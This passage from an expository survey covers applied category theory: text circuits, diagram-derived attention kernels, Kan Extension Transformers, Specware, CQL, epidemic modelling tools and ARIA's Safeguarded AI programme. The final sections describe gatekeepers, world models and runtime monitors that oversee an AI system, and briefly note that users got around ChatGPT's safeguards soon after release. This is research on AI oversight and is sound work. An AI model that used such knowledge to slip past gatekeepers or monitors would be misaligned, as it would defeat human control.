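Every occurrence of "follows" uses the same box, so boxes learned from short texts can be assembled into a circuit for a text of any length. Tiffany Duneau and colleagues at Quantinuum tested this in *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2024). In their model, the wires carry quantum states and the boxes are quantum operations with adjustable numbers. They trained the boxes on small texts with an ordinary computer, then composed them into larger circuits to answer questions about larger texts. They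 also ran an experiment on the company's H1-1 quantum processor. The computation needed for a straightforward simulation doubles with every additional quantum bit, so large enough texts would require a quantum computer.

The circuits generalised to the larger texts. Duneau and colleagues also tried a transformer, an older type of recurrent network and GPT-4, and none of these generalised. This is a real advantage, but the texts were small and artificial, and the researchers wrote them to suit the model. The circuit also specifies which words refer to which person and who does what to whom, a hard part of the problem that the other models had to work out from the words. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary neural network with the same wires and boxes, which would also show whether the quantum part contributes anything. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about current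 models.

Composition also does not guarantee that the circuit remains accurate as texts grow. If each box works correctly with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the probability that no box makes an error is 0.90 for 10 boxes and 0.37 for 100. The circuit can generalise to very long texts only if its boxes are almost perfect or their errors cancel.

Usefully, we can inspect each box in a circuit separately. For instance, we can check whether two "turns around" boxes in a row leave a direction unchanged, as they should. If they do, the same holds in every text where the phrase occurs twice in succession. Duneau and colleagues inspected the learned words and their interactions in a similar way.

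Sean Tull and colleagues, also at Quantinuum, developed the idea in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024). They describe a model as a string diagram with a concrete function in each box, and an interpretation assigns human concepts to the parts. A transformer has a diagram too, but we usually don't know what its internal wires mean. Linear models, rule-based models, causal models and text circuits are easier to interpret because their parts correspond to things people can name. People can then use the diagrams to explain a model's behavior, for example by showing that an input cannot affect an output because no path leads from one to the other.

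That last kind of explanation is a proof about the model, provided the diagram is accurate. But the general case for interpretability rests on definitions and worked examples. A user study could test whether people who have the diagram predict a model's errors better than people who don't. Tull and colleagues also leave open how to learn models with such meaningful parts in practice. If a wire is only labeled "direction", the trained model may still use it for something else.

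### Faster attention from diagrams

At each position in a text, the attention mechanism of a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. It first computes a score xᵢ for each position and then returns

Σᵢ e^(xᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ),

where vᵢ is the vector at position i. For 10,000 positions there are 100 million scores. A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and a simple program wastes most of its time moving the scores between the two.

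In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which avoids this by processing the positions in blocks and keeping running totals. Suppose three positions have e^x equal to 1, 3 and 4, and their values are 10, 20 and 5. After the first two, the totals are 10 + 60 = 70 for the numerator and 4 for the denominator. The third brings them to 90 and 8, so the result is 90/8 = 11.25. The program can discard each score once it has updated the totals. In practice it also tracks the largest score, to avoid numbers that are too big. This is a fold, like the recurrent networks described earlier.

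In *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024), Vincent Abbott and Gioele Zardini derive programs like FlashAttention from string diagrams. Each wire stands for an array, and its labels record how the program divides the array and which memory holds each piece. Rules for the diagrams determine when an operation that works block by block will still do so with further operations attached. One can also use the labels to estimate how much data the program moves. Abbott and Zardini present the method partly as a way to shorten development, since FlashAttention went through three versions in three years.

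A 2025 paper with further colleagues, *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, used the diagrams to design a new operation, spherical attention, for studying how genes regulate one another. It replaces the formula above with

Σᵢ xᵢ vᵢ / √(Σᵢ xᵢ²).

This also needs only two running totals, and it avoids exponentials, which are slow because only a few units on the processor can compute them. With scores 3 and 4 and values 10 and 20, the totals are 3×10 + 4×20 = 110 and 3² + 4² = 25, and the result is 110/√25 = 22.

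On an Nvidia A100 processor, their program was about as fast as FlashAttention and 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software. FlashAttention is harder to match, because programmers had tuned it by hand for years. The gain over PyTorch is less impressive, since Abbott and Zardini credit FlashAttention with a sixfold gain over PyTorch. Spherical attention is a different function from ordinary attention, so its speed is useful only if networks that use it are accurate enough.

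The diagrams guarantee that, if one applies the rules correctly, the program that works in blocks computes the same function as the original formula in exact arithmetic. This guarantee applies only to the algorithm, so it does not cover rounding or errors in the code for the processor. It also does not establish whether the network's answers are good.

### Kan Extension Transformers

A Kan extension extends a functor from one category to a larger one, assuming as little as possible. Suppose a courier charges 3 euros for a 1-kilogram parcel and 6 euros for a 5-kilogram parcel, and heavier parcels never cost less. For a 3-kilogram parcel, the left Kan extension gives the lowest price consistent with the list, 3 euros, and the right Kan extension gives the highest, 6 euros. The objects are weights, with an arrow from each weight to every larger one, and a functor to prices is a price list that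 preserves the order. In general, the left extension builds the value at a new object from the known objects that have arrows to it, and the right extension uses the known objects that the new object has arrows to.

If the arrows carry numerical strengths W(c, d), the left extension can take the form of a weighted sum, Σ_c W(c, d) F(c), which resembles attention. *Kan Extension Transformers* (2026), by Sridhar Mahadevan of Adobe Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, builds on this resemblance. Its layers sum over small groups of tokens, such as neighbouring pairs, as well as single tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

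In the revised paper, Mahadevan no longer claims that every learned weighted sum is a Kan extension. A sum qualifies only if, among other conditions, its weights come from the arrows of a category, and learned attention weights generally don't. For most of the networks in the paper, the mathematics is therefore an analogy, and its theorems don't apply.

The revision also changes how to read the experiments. They measure perplexity, which is low if a model gives high probability to the actual next token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, and 1 means it is certain and right. A fair test must hide from the model the tokens it has to predict. The following results are for the Geometric Transformer, a related design that gives an ordinary transformer an extra layer for mixing neighbouring positions.

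| Model | Access to later tokens | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 163.9 | 124.5 |
| Geometric Transformer | none | 157.7 | 127.2 |
| Geometric, using its own predictions | indirect | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Geometric, mixing in both directions | direct | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Transformer with a hint | direct | 2.02 | 1.38 |

The spectacular results in the last three rows come from the model having information about the answer. This is less obvious in the third row. Suppose the text is "the cat sat", and the model at "the" has to predict "cat". The extra layer gives it the prediction made at the next position, where the model has already read "cat". If that prediction is "sat" or "purred", it reveals a lot about the missing word. Mahadevan had blocked this path during the backward pass of training, but he now explains that this does not stop information from flowing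 forward. In his lecture slides *Analysis of the Geometric Transformer*, he also acknowledges that his previous lecture compared a model with access to later tokens to one without.

In the fair comparison, the Geometric Transformer is 4 per cent better than the transformer on one dataset and 2 per cent worse on the other. Mahadevan reports that the main version of his Kan Extension Transformer was the best of the fair models on WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103. But each result comes from a single training run and is reported without parameter counts, so chance or a larger network might explain the differences. The networks in the main comparison had two layers and were trained on about 20 million tokens, counting repetitions. The paper describes the study as modest in scale.

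These designs grew out of *GAIA* (2024), in which Mahadevan proposed organising transformer modules into a hierarchy modelled on points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. His 2026 tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers*, extends the programme to trustworthy AI. He describes environments that admit a claim or skill only after checking it against evidence, and states that "admission is a formal guarantee".

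In one of the tutorial's experiments, a student project produced a network eight times as fast as a transformer on 4 × 4 Sudoku, a puzzle with only 288 possible solutions. Another experiment tested Lasko, a method that searches for pairs of edits to an AI agent's instructions whose order matters. For ten edits, Lasko needed 11 tests, while trying every ordered pair took 91. Mahadevan reports that a search over single edits failed altogether on this benchmark. The reduction in tests is useful if it carries over to less artificial cases, but it does not show that the admitted instructions are safe.

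The Sudoku network uses a training penalty that Mahadevan calls diagrammatic backpropagation. If two paths through a diagram should give the same result, the penalty is the squared difference between their results. Training reduces this difference on the training examples, but unlike an equivariant layer, the trained network can still violate the required equality.

*The Cognitive Categorical Transformer* (Kari, 2026) tests related ideas on a larger scale. Kari added several components to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and trained versions with and without them on WikiText-103 for the same number of steps. Perplexity was 21.27 with the additions and 24.19 without them. Retraining without the component that passes messages between groups of tokens gave a perplexity of 23.72, so that component accounts for 84 per cent of the improvement.

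The enlarged model has 306 million weights, about two and a half times as many as GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium, with about 355 million, would be a better baseline. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 26.4 for GPT-2 Medium before any training on this dataset, so after such training it might well do better than 21.27, although perplexities computed in different ways are not strictly comparable. Removing the component also made the model smaller. Given Mahadevan's experience, it would be worth checking independently that the component never receives later tokens.

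Kari's negative results are perhaps more informative. Three additions that encouraged the network to satisfy consistency equations, including one that penalised curvature, did not help. Kari concludes that adding new connections improves language modelling but enforcing consistency does not. This is discouraging for verification, since a guarantee is usually an equation or inequality that the network must satisfy. However, a constraint can be worth having for safety even if it does not improve perplexity.

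### Built-in structure and learned structure

A clean test of a categorical design would compare networks with the same number of weights, the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning. None of the network comparisons above clearly meets this standard. Independent replication is also scarce. Other researchers have adopted triple messages, but they worked with the inventors in the main early case. The largest model, Kari's, is tiny compared with current language models.

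Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a general reason to doubt that such designs will matter at larger scale. It argues that, over the history of AI, general methods that exploit more computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. A recent example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had layers that respect rotations and translations in space. AlphaFold 3 dropped this requirement from the part that generates the structure, which was instead trained on randomly rotated and shifted examples.

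Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Johann Brehmer and colleagues trained equivariant transformers, which have symmetry built in, and ordinary transformers to predict how rigid bodies collide, using varying amounts of data and computation. The equivariant networks learned more from the same data, though the others caught up if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples. The equivariant networks were more accurate at every level of computation tested. The symmetry in this problem is exact and known in advance, whereas the corresponding structure in language is harder to identify.

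Building a symmetry into a network can make it safer, apart from any effect on accuracy, because the network then respects the symmetry on every input. A network that has learned the symmetry from examples may violate it on an unusual input, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

Even so, one can get this guarantee without a special architecture. Take any function f on images with two pixels, and let S be the operation that swaps them. The function

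g(x) = (f(x) + S f(Sx)) / 2

is exactly equivariant, whatever f is. If f sends (1, 5) to (8, 14) and (5, 1) to (16, 10), for example, then g sends (1, 5) to (9, 15) and (5, 1) to (15, 9). The same averaging works for any finite group of linear transformations, at the cost of running the network once for each of them. For the shifts of a ring of 1,000 pixels, that means 1,000 runs per image, while a convolutional layer gives the same guarantee in one.

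## Tools for specifications, data and scientific models used in practice

Engineers and scientists have also used software built on category theory to specify programs, move data between databases and model epidemics. The oldest of these tools is Specware, which the Kestrel Institute developed in the 1990s and Boeing tried out on aircraft design. Such tools can check that a description is well formed and that its parts fit together, but not that it describes the world accurately.

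### Gluing specifications together

A specification in Specware lists types, operations on them and axioms. An arrow from specification A to specification B translates the types and operations of A into those of B so that every axiom of A becomes a theorem of B. Specifications and these arrows form a category.

In *Specware*, Anton (2001) joins two small specifications. The first has a type E and a relation rr with the axiom "a rr a" (reflexivity). The second has a type E and a relation tr with the axiom "if a tr b and b tr c, then a tr c" (transitivity). To specify that both describe the same relation, we add a third specification with one type, one relation and no axioms, and draw an arrow from it to each of the others. The colimit of this diagram has one type, one relation ≤ and both axioms, so ≤ is a preorder. Without the third specification, the colimit would have two types and two unrelated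 relations.

In general, the colimit of a diagram is an object that receives an arrow from every object in the diagram, compatibly with the diagram's own arrows. For any other object with such a family of arrows, there is exactly one arrow from the colimit to it that is compatible with both families. For example, suppose we translate rr and tr into relations between numbers. If both become "at most", the translations agree on the shared part and combine into one translation of the preorder. If rr becomes "at most" and tr becomes "less than", each translation is valid separately, but they disagree on the shared part, so they cannot be combined.

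*The Architecture of SPECWARE, a Formal Software Development System* (Srinivas and McDonald, 1996) describes the colimit as gluing parts together along their overlaps. Specware computes colimits automatically, but the result may be useless. For example, if we glue a specification of a reflexive relation to one with the axiom "never a ≤ a", the colimit contains both axioms, and only an empty type can satisfy both. Specware still computes this colimit, though a theorem prover may find the contradiction.

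### From a specification to code

A developer turns a specification into a program by refining it step by step, each time expressing its types and operations in terms of more concrete ones. Srinivas and McDonald refine an ordered type to the natural numbers. In their definition of "less than", nothing is less than 0, and x < y + 1 exactly when x < y or x = y. So 1 < 3 because 1 < 2, and 1 < 2 because 1 = 1. The developer must then prove that this definition satisfies the axioms for the order.

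Refinements can be applied one after another, and they can be glued together as specifications can. In another of Anton's examples, one refinement turns sets into sequences and another turns passwords into natural numbers. Specware combines them into a refinement from sets of passwords to sequences of natural numbers. This works only if the refinements agree wherever the specifications overlap. The last step translates the most concrete specification into a language such as Lisp. Srinivas and McDonald show part of a generated program that stores bags (collections that may contain repeats) as lists. The lists *a, a, b* and *a, b, a* stand for the same bag, so the program compares two bags by testing whether one list is a rearrangement of the other.

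A refinement can be correct even if the specification isn't what its author intended. Srinivas and McDonald call their order a total order, in which any two different elements can be compared. But the two axioms they print require only that no element is less than itself and that the relation is transitive. The proper subset relation satisfies both axioms, but neither {a} nor {b} is a subset of the other. Their own refinement is unaffected because it uses the natural numbers, which are totally ordered. Another developer could refine the same specification to sets, complete every proof, and get a sorting program for elements that have no definite order.

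### Specware at Boeing

A Boeing team used Specware in 1997 to generate a small component for a mechanical design task, and in 1998 and 1999 to generate a larger program that places electrical equipment on an airliner's shelves. *Systems Synthesis* (Williamson, 2001) explains the method with specifications for manufactured panels. One contains the physics (mass is volume times density), another the geometry (a box's volume is height times length times width), and a third the materials, where the alloy aluminium 7075 is given a density of 20. All three must be joined to calculate that a 2 × 3 × 1 box of this alloy, with volume 6, has mass 120.

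The specification gives the density as 20, without units, whereas the real density is about 2.8 grams per cubic centimetre. The 20 is probably a placeholder. But if it appeared in a real design, the computed masses would be wrong even though every type would still match and every theorem would still follow from the axioms.

Healy (1999) announced the equipment program to other category theorists in *Industrial application*. The program minimises wiring while respecting constraints on where equipment can go. Healy reported that engineers thought it could be very useful, but called it applied research that Boeing had not yet put into ordinary use. According to Williamson, the team also proved the software correct, often by hand.

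In 1999 the team changed some of the specifications and replayed the derivation. Specware records the steps from the specification to the code, so it can apply them again after a change and identify which ones need rework. Williamson, Healy and Barker argue in *Reuse of Knowledge at an Appropriate Level of Abstraction* that companies should reuse this kind of knowledge as well as finished code. For instance, a design program and a factory scheduler could both use the same specification of how a part is manufactured.

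Williamson says that writing the full set of specifications and refinements took about twice as long as ordinary development. The extra time could be worthwhile if later changes took much less work, but he lists the savings on maintenance and reuse among the questions that needed further study, along with the power of the theorem prover, the performance of generated code in embedded systems, and whether the method works for large applications. Healy and Williamson (2000), who were advocates of the method, conclude in *Applying Category Theory to Derive Engineering Software from Encoded Knowledge* that they had demonstrated feasibility but that the technology needed more development to be generally usable.

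### A trial against a conventional team

*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes the experiment that provides the best outside evidence on Specware. Two companies received the same requirements for software that controls an entrance gate with a card reader and a four-digit PIN. One used a conventional process rated Level 4 of 5 on the Capability Maturity Model, a standard scale for how well an organisation manages software development. The other used Specware. The customer had hidden two faults in the requirements to see whether the teams would find them. The University of Maryland then ran 7,000 tests on each program, 200 for each of the 35 most common kinds of use.

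| | Conventional team | Specware team |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on requirements | 83 | 178 |
| Hours on implementation | 47 | 283 |
| Hours on management | 385 | 8 |
| Total hours | 762 | 557 |
| Lines of C++ | 296 | 398 |
| Transactions without a critical failure | 56% | 77% |

Both teams fell short of the 99 per cent target. The Specware team found faults in the requirements that the other team missed, but did not document and remove them. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that fixing two errors would have raised the Specware team's score to 98 per cent. The team first wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, then converted it into Specware specifications. A bug in Specware's code generator caused delays, and the team ran out of time to prove anything.

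Williamson's account is more favourable to Specware than the published paper by Widmaier and colleagues. He writes that the Specware team misread an ambiguous requirement that the other team happened to read correctly, and that the conventional system was relatively undocumented. The paper, however, describes the conventional team's documentation as very good and the Specware team's as poor. Williamson also reports that the study found the Specware approach "better by far" though immature. Widmaier and colleagues conclude that the Specware approach produced more reliable software, but recommend a hybrid of the two methods.

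Neither account supports a strong claim about category theory. Only one team used each method, on one small program, and people may differ more than methods do. Widmaier and colleagues attribute the Specware team's advantage to careful analysis of the requirements and an executable prototype, neither of which requires colimits. The team also skipped the proofs, so the result gives little evidence of how reliable verified software would have been.

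### Later uses and limited adoption

Kestrel's own list of users was longer. According to Anton's slides, Motorola wrote a kernel specification for a secure operating system in Specware and used it in a commercial processor. Williamson reports that Specware did not generate that system's code. Anton also reports that a Kestrel scheduler planned 10,000 airlift movements in 3 to 8 minutes, while two other programs took 2.5 hours and 36 hours. These figures come from the developer, and they don't measure the benefit of composing specifications, because much of the speed must come from the algorithm and one of the slower programs was a simulator.

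The later projects moved closer to machine-checked proof. Smith, Westfold and colleagues (2015), in *Synthesis of Concurrent Garbage Collectors*, used Specware to generate garbage collectors, programs that recover memory an application no longer needs. The user supplies a specification and a script of the transformations to apply. Each transformation produces a more concrete specification and can also produce a proof that the step is correct, which the proof assistant Isabelle then checks. The proofs for one family of collectors were more than 33,000 lines long. When the team moved on to a new kind of collector, they kept over 65 per cent of the script's text unchanged. This supports Williamson's hope that derivations can be reused, at least when the same experts work on closely related programs.

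The proofs cover the steps from one specification to the next, so they do not by themselves establish that the translation into Lisp is correct. Kestrel Institute's *HACMS Project* describes a similar approach to software for TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. Kestrel Institute now offers the tool on GitHub (*Specware*).

Specware did not become a standard engineering tool, and the early reports suggest why. Users had to invest heavily before seeing any benefit, the code generators were incomplete, and experts who could do the proofs were scarce. Anton's slides list frequent questions, including whether customers would really write and maintain programs in Specware's own language and what would happen to their existing code. Even a perfect theory of composition would not have solved these problems for Boeing's engineers.

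The benefit of category theory seems clearer for Specware's developers than for its users. Srinivas and McDonald recall that their first version contained special code for one kind of colimit and was hard to maintain. They later added a layer of pure category theory, which took only days to write because the definitions were so precise. Several kinds of diagram could then share one graphical interface, and the code became much shorter. This account comes from the developers themselves and includes no measurements.

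### Databases as functors

The Categorical Query Language (CQL) applies category theory to databases. It treats a schema, the plan of a database, as a category whose objects are tables and whose arrows are columns that refer from one table to another. Equations between paths of arrows express business rules. The data form a functor from the schema to the category of sets, which assigns a set of rows to each table and a function to each arrow.

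Suppose an old database has these two tables.

| Employee | works |
|---|---|
| Ana | Sales |
| Ben | Sales |
| Carl | Support |

| Department | head |
|---|---|
| Sales | Ana |
| Support | Carl |

Its schema has the rule works(head(d)) = d, meaning that the head of a department works in that department. A new system has the tables Person and Team, with arrows team from Person to Team and boss from Person to Person. It requires team(boss(p)) = team(p), so everybody is in the same team as their boss.

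To migrate the data, we define a functor F from the new schema to the old one. It sends Person to Employee, Team to Department, the arrow "team" to "works", and the arrow "boss" to the path "works, then head". The new data are the composite I ∘ F. To find Ben's boss, for example, we look up his department, Sales, and then its head, Ana. Ana and Carl become their own bosses.

Before moving any rows, CQL must check that F respects the new rule. The left-hand side becomes works(head(works(p))), which equals the right-hand side, works(p), by the old rule with d = works(p). So the new rule will hold for any data that satisfy the old one. In categorical terms, F and I are both functors, and a composite of functors is a functor.

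The check would catch two kinds of mistake here. If someone mapped boss to works alone, a person's boss would be a department, so the types would not match. If the old schema lacked its rule, the proof would fail even if every current row satisfied it, because someone could later make Carl head of Sales, and Ben's boss would then be in a different team. An ordinary database with the same constraint would normally report the problem only when it received rows that broke the constraint.

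If Ben actually works in Support, however, the migration will copy the error. CQL also will not detect the mistake if someone maps a home telephone number to a column for work numbers, provided both have the same type and no rule distinguishes them. No algorithm can decide for every schema whether its rules imply a given equation, so a prover must sometimes stop without an answer or run forever.

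Two other operations, the left and right Kan extensions described earlier with the courier's prices, move data in the same direction as F and can merge or join tables. Together with colimits, they can integrate databases that overlap. If one laboratory lists "CO2" and another "Carbon Dioxide", a user has to declare that these are the same substance, and the software then merges the rows. If the laboratories record different molecular masses for it, the merger implies that two different numbers are equal, and a prover can report this contradiction.

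### Reported uses of CQL

CQL's developer, Conexus (2022), describes itself as a spin-out from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded in 2015 to commercialise this approach, with clients in energy, banking and government. Its page *System Migration Integrity* reports a project that moved pension data to a third party and found and repaired conflicts between the two systems' business rules. The page also describes merging two organisations' experimental databases. These uses are plausible because the check on F can reveal conflicting rules, but the page doesn't give the number of conflicts, the cost or a comparison with other software.

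Published research involving CQL's developers gives more detail. *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (2020) presents a data science application that they carried out with Stanford University's chemical engineering department. In 2019 Kristopher Brown, David Spivak and Ryan Wisnesky described how to integrate the Open Quantum Materials Database with other collections of materials data. Spivak and Wisnesky also worked with NIST researchers on databases of manufacturing services, using FQL, a forerunner of CQL. These projects show that the method can handle real schemas, but they are not independent evidence that it saves money or prevents more errors than a careful team using ordinary tools would.

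*CQL Data Modeling* (2019) claims that CQL makes data migration and integration "better", "cheaper" and "faster". "Better" has a precise meaning where the user has written down the relevant rules. "Cheaper" and "faster" are empirical claims, and teams would have to do the same migration with and without CQL to test them.

Baez reports that Conexus also uses related methods to validate the output of language models. When a model proposes a database entry or a mapping between schemas, the same checks can reject it if it breaks a stated rule. They cannot detect an invented pension contribution that breaks no rule.

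### Epidemic models built from parts

AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for the Julia programming language, stores scientific models similarly to CQL. A model's diagram is a small database, with tables for its parts and columns for how they connect. In epidemiology, many modellers use stock-and-flow diagrams, in which a stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of infected people, and a flow moves people from one stock to another. John Baez, Xiaoyan Li, Sophie Libkind, Nathaniel Osgood and Evan Patterson published a categorical treatment of these diagrams in 2022, with a Julia package called StockFlow. Osgood, an epidemiological modeller, had advised the Canadian province of Saskatchewan during the COVID-19 pandemic.

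A basic model has stocks S, I and R for susceptible, infected and recovered people, and N for the total population. People become infected at the rate βSI/N and recover at the rate γI. A second model describes vaccination, which moves people from S to a new stock V at the rate νS. Gluing the diagrams along S is a colimit, like gluing specifications. The differential equations for the whole then follow from those for the parts, by adding up the flows at each shared stock:

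dS/dt = −βSI/N − νS.

With S = 900, I = 100, N = 1,000, β = 0.3 and ν = 0.01 per day, 27 people become infected each day and 9 are vaccinated, so S falls by 36.

This model has a mistake that its form does not reveal. Because we glued only S, N is still S + I + R and leaves out the vaccinated. If S = 500, I = 100, R = 0 and V = 400 at some later time, the model divides by 600 instead of 1,000 and predicts 25 new infections a day, while the intended formula gives 15. Including N in both diagrams and sharing it as well fixes this, because the joined model then counts people in all four stocks. StockFlow supports this, but the modeller has to know that the vaccinated still mix with everyone else.

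The software can also split a model into groups using a pullback, which pairs up matching parts of two models. Combining the basic model with a list of ten age groups gives 30 stocks and 100 infection flows, because people in each group can infect people in all ten. Writing 100 terms by hand is error-prone, so the pullback generates them from one infection flow and the list of groups. The 100 contact rates still have to come from data.

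A web application, ModelCollab, lets people build such diagrams together without knowing any category theory. In 2020, Patterson and Micah Halter used AlgebraicJulia to rebuild part of COEXIST, a COVID-19 model that informed policy in the UK. These examples show that the tools can express realistic models. The tools probably reduce mistakes and make models faster to change, but there is no reason to expect more accurate forecasts, since the same equations give the same forecasts however they are written.

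The US defence research agency DARPA supported work of this kind in its programme on Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM). AlgebraicJulia was one of several components, alongside tools that extract models from papers and code, fit them to data and run simulations. The programme evaluated the tools on epidemiological scenarios. Even if the whole set saved modellers a lot of time, measuring category theory's contribution would require a comparison in which they kept the other tools but combined their models by hand.

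### CatColab and models written by AI

CatColab is a newer tool from the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory and whose British branch receives public funding through the Safeguarded AI programme. It runs in a web browser and lets a user choose the kind of model to build, such as a database schema, a stock-and-flow diagram or a causal loop diagram. Each kind has its own analyses and its own rules about which parts may be connected.

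In a causal loop diagram, an arrow is positive if an increase in one quantity increases another, and negative if it decreases the other. The sign of a path is the product of the signs along it, so assigning signs to paths is a functor. Suppose more infections cause more worry, more worry causes more social distancing, and more distancing causes fewer infections. The signs in this loop are +, + and −, so their product is negative and the loop tends to restrain the epidemic. CatColab can search a large diagram for such loops. If people instead respond to worry by travelling to relatives, the user has given the arrow from worry to distancing the wrong sign, and the analysis will be wrong too.

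Tools with strict rules about form are an attractive target for language models, because software can immediately reject many bad outputs. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) tested language models on reaction networks, which describe how quantities turn into one another and can express the same epidemic models. The test's formal language was not one of the categorical tools. After extra training on synthetic examples, a small open model with 7 billion parameters translated English descriptions into exactly the right network in up to 84.5 per cent of cases. Larger models still did better, and the results predate current models.

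The remaining errors matter more if they are well formed. Suppose a description says that recovered people are immune, but a language model writes a network in which they become susceptible again. The correct network and the incorrect one both obey every rule of the formal language. With β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and no births or deaths, the correct network predicts that the epidemic dies out, while the incorrect one predicts that two thirds of the population will stay infected indefinitely.

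## The Safeguarded AI programme and Symbolica

Two organisations have made category theory part of large AI projects, though both have since changed direction. The UK agency ARIA is putting £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Symbolica, a start-up with offices in San Francisco and London, raised more than $30 million and set out to design AI models with categorical methods.

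### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the framework behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

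Guaranteed safe AI requires a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that the system never breaks a rule or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

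Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a vaccine store and tries to save electricity. The specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 8 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by 0 to 2 degrees during an hour without cooling, depending on the weather and how often people open the door. The model also assumes that the temperature never rises while the cooling is on. A program called a gatekeeper checks every action the AI system proposes. At 5 degrees, an hour without cooling leads to 7 degrees at most, so the gatekeeper allows it. At 6.5 degrees, the result could be 8.5, so the gatekeeper refuses and a simple backup controller turns the cooling on.

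The gatekeeper allows the cooling to be switched off only when the store is at 6 degrees or below. It never checks more than one hour ahead, but by induction on the hours, a store that starts at or below 8 degrees will never exceed 8 degrees according to the world model. The proof is about the actions, not the AI system's weights, so it holds however large and opaque the system is.

The world model gives a range for the temperature but no probabilities within it, so the guarantee holds however people use the door. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general, since an accurate model of it would itself amount to a human-level AI system. Free choice of this kind is hard to combine with chance, which is why ARIA funds research on imprecise probability.

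Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the bottom is a simulator that a machine has learned and nobody can interpret. Further up are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and above those are models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Let f be the real dynamics, g the dynamics of the abstract model, and *a* the relation between each real state and its abstract descriptions. The abstraction is sound if

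a ∘ f ≤ g ∘ a,

which means that whatever the real system does next, the abstract model allows for it. Category theorists call this an oplax morphism. It is more forgiving than the rule for simulations of Moore machines, which required an equation. In the vaccine store, the actual rise only has to be somewhere between 0 and 2 degrees.

### ARIA's original plan

ARIA says its early 2024 thesis had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The second, political aim was to use these demonstrations to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

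The programme had three parts. Theorists and programmers would create languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use them. Other teams would test the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. By April 2025 the applications part had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

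Category theory's main role was in the modelling languages. A power grid involves differential equations, random demand, software and perhaps a neural network, each with its own modelling tradition. ARIA wanted a common language in which people could express models from all these traditions and join them together. The intended result is a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA funded 22 theory projects for this purpose, and nine have a categorical term in their titles, such as "string diagrams" or "profunctors". Some of the others come from control theory and the study of algorithms, including Mirco Giacobbe's project on certificates for random processes.

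The most ambitious version of this goal is, in ARIA's words, "something like Codd's 1970 relational model", the theory behind SQL databases. Specware also offered a common language for specifications, but few engineers adopted it, partly because specifications took so long to write. ARIA expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of its language. If agents can write specifications and proofs quickly, that obstacle becomes much smaller, but people still have to decide whether a specification is the right one.

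### Whether the world model can be good enough

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that the hardest parts are the world model and the specification, which proofs do not supply. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

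Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the state of the world in enough detail to start a precise simulation. Researchers needed years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who now directs Safeguarded AI, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, if the thermometer in the vaccine store can be wrong by half a degree, the gatekeeper can let the cooling switch off only when the thermometer reads 5.5 degrees or below, and the guarantee then holds without exact knowledge of the temperature.

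This is a good reply to the argument about measurement, but somebody still has to know that the thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree and that the temperature never rises by more than 2 degrees an hour. If a delivery driver leaves the door open on a hot day, the temperature might rise by 4 degrees, from 6 to 10. We could put 4 degrees into the world model, but then the AI system could turn the cooling off only at 4 degrees or below, which saves less electricity. A model that allows for everything conceivable would never let the system turn the cooling off.

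Composition does not help us find these numbers. We could use Capucci and Myers's rules to join the store to a lorry and a clinic, but the resulting certificate would be wrong if the figure for the door was wrong. Cautious bounds also accumulate along such a chain, as they do with Lipschitz constants.

Ammann proposes another safeguard for when the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and hands control to the backup controller if they disagree. In the store, a monitor that reads the thermometer every minute could detect the open door long before the temperature reached 8 degrees. This works if the danger develops slowly and the backup controller can still recover, but it would not help against a single irreversible action.

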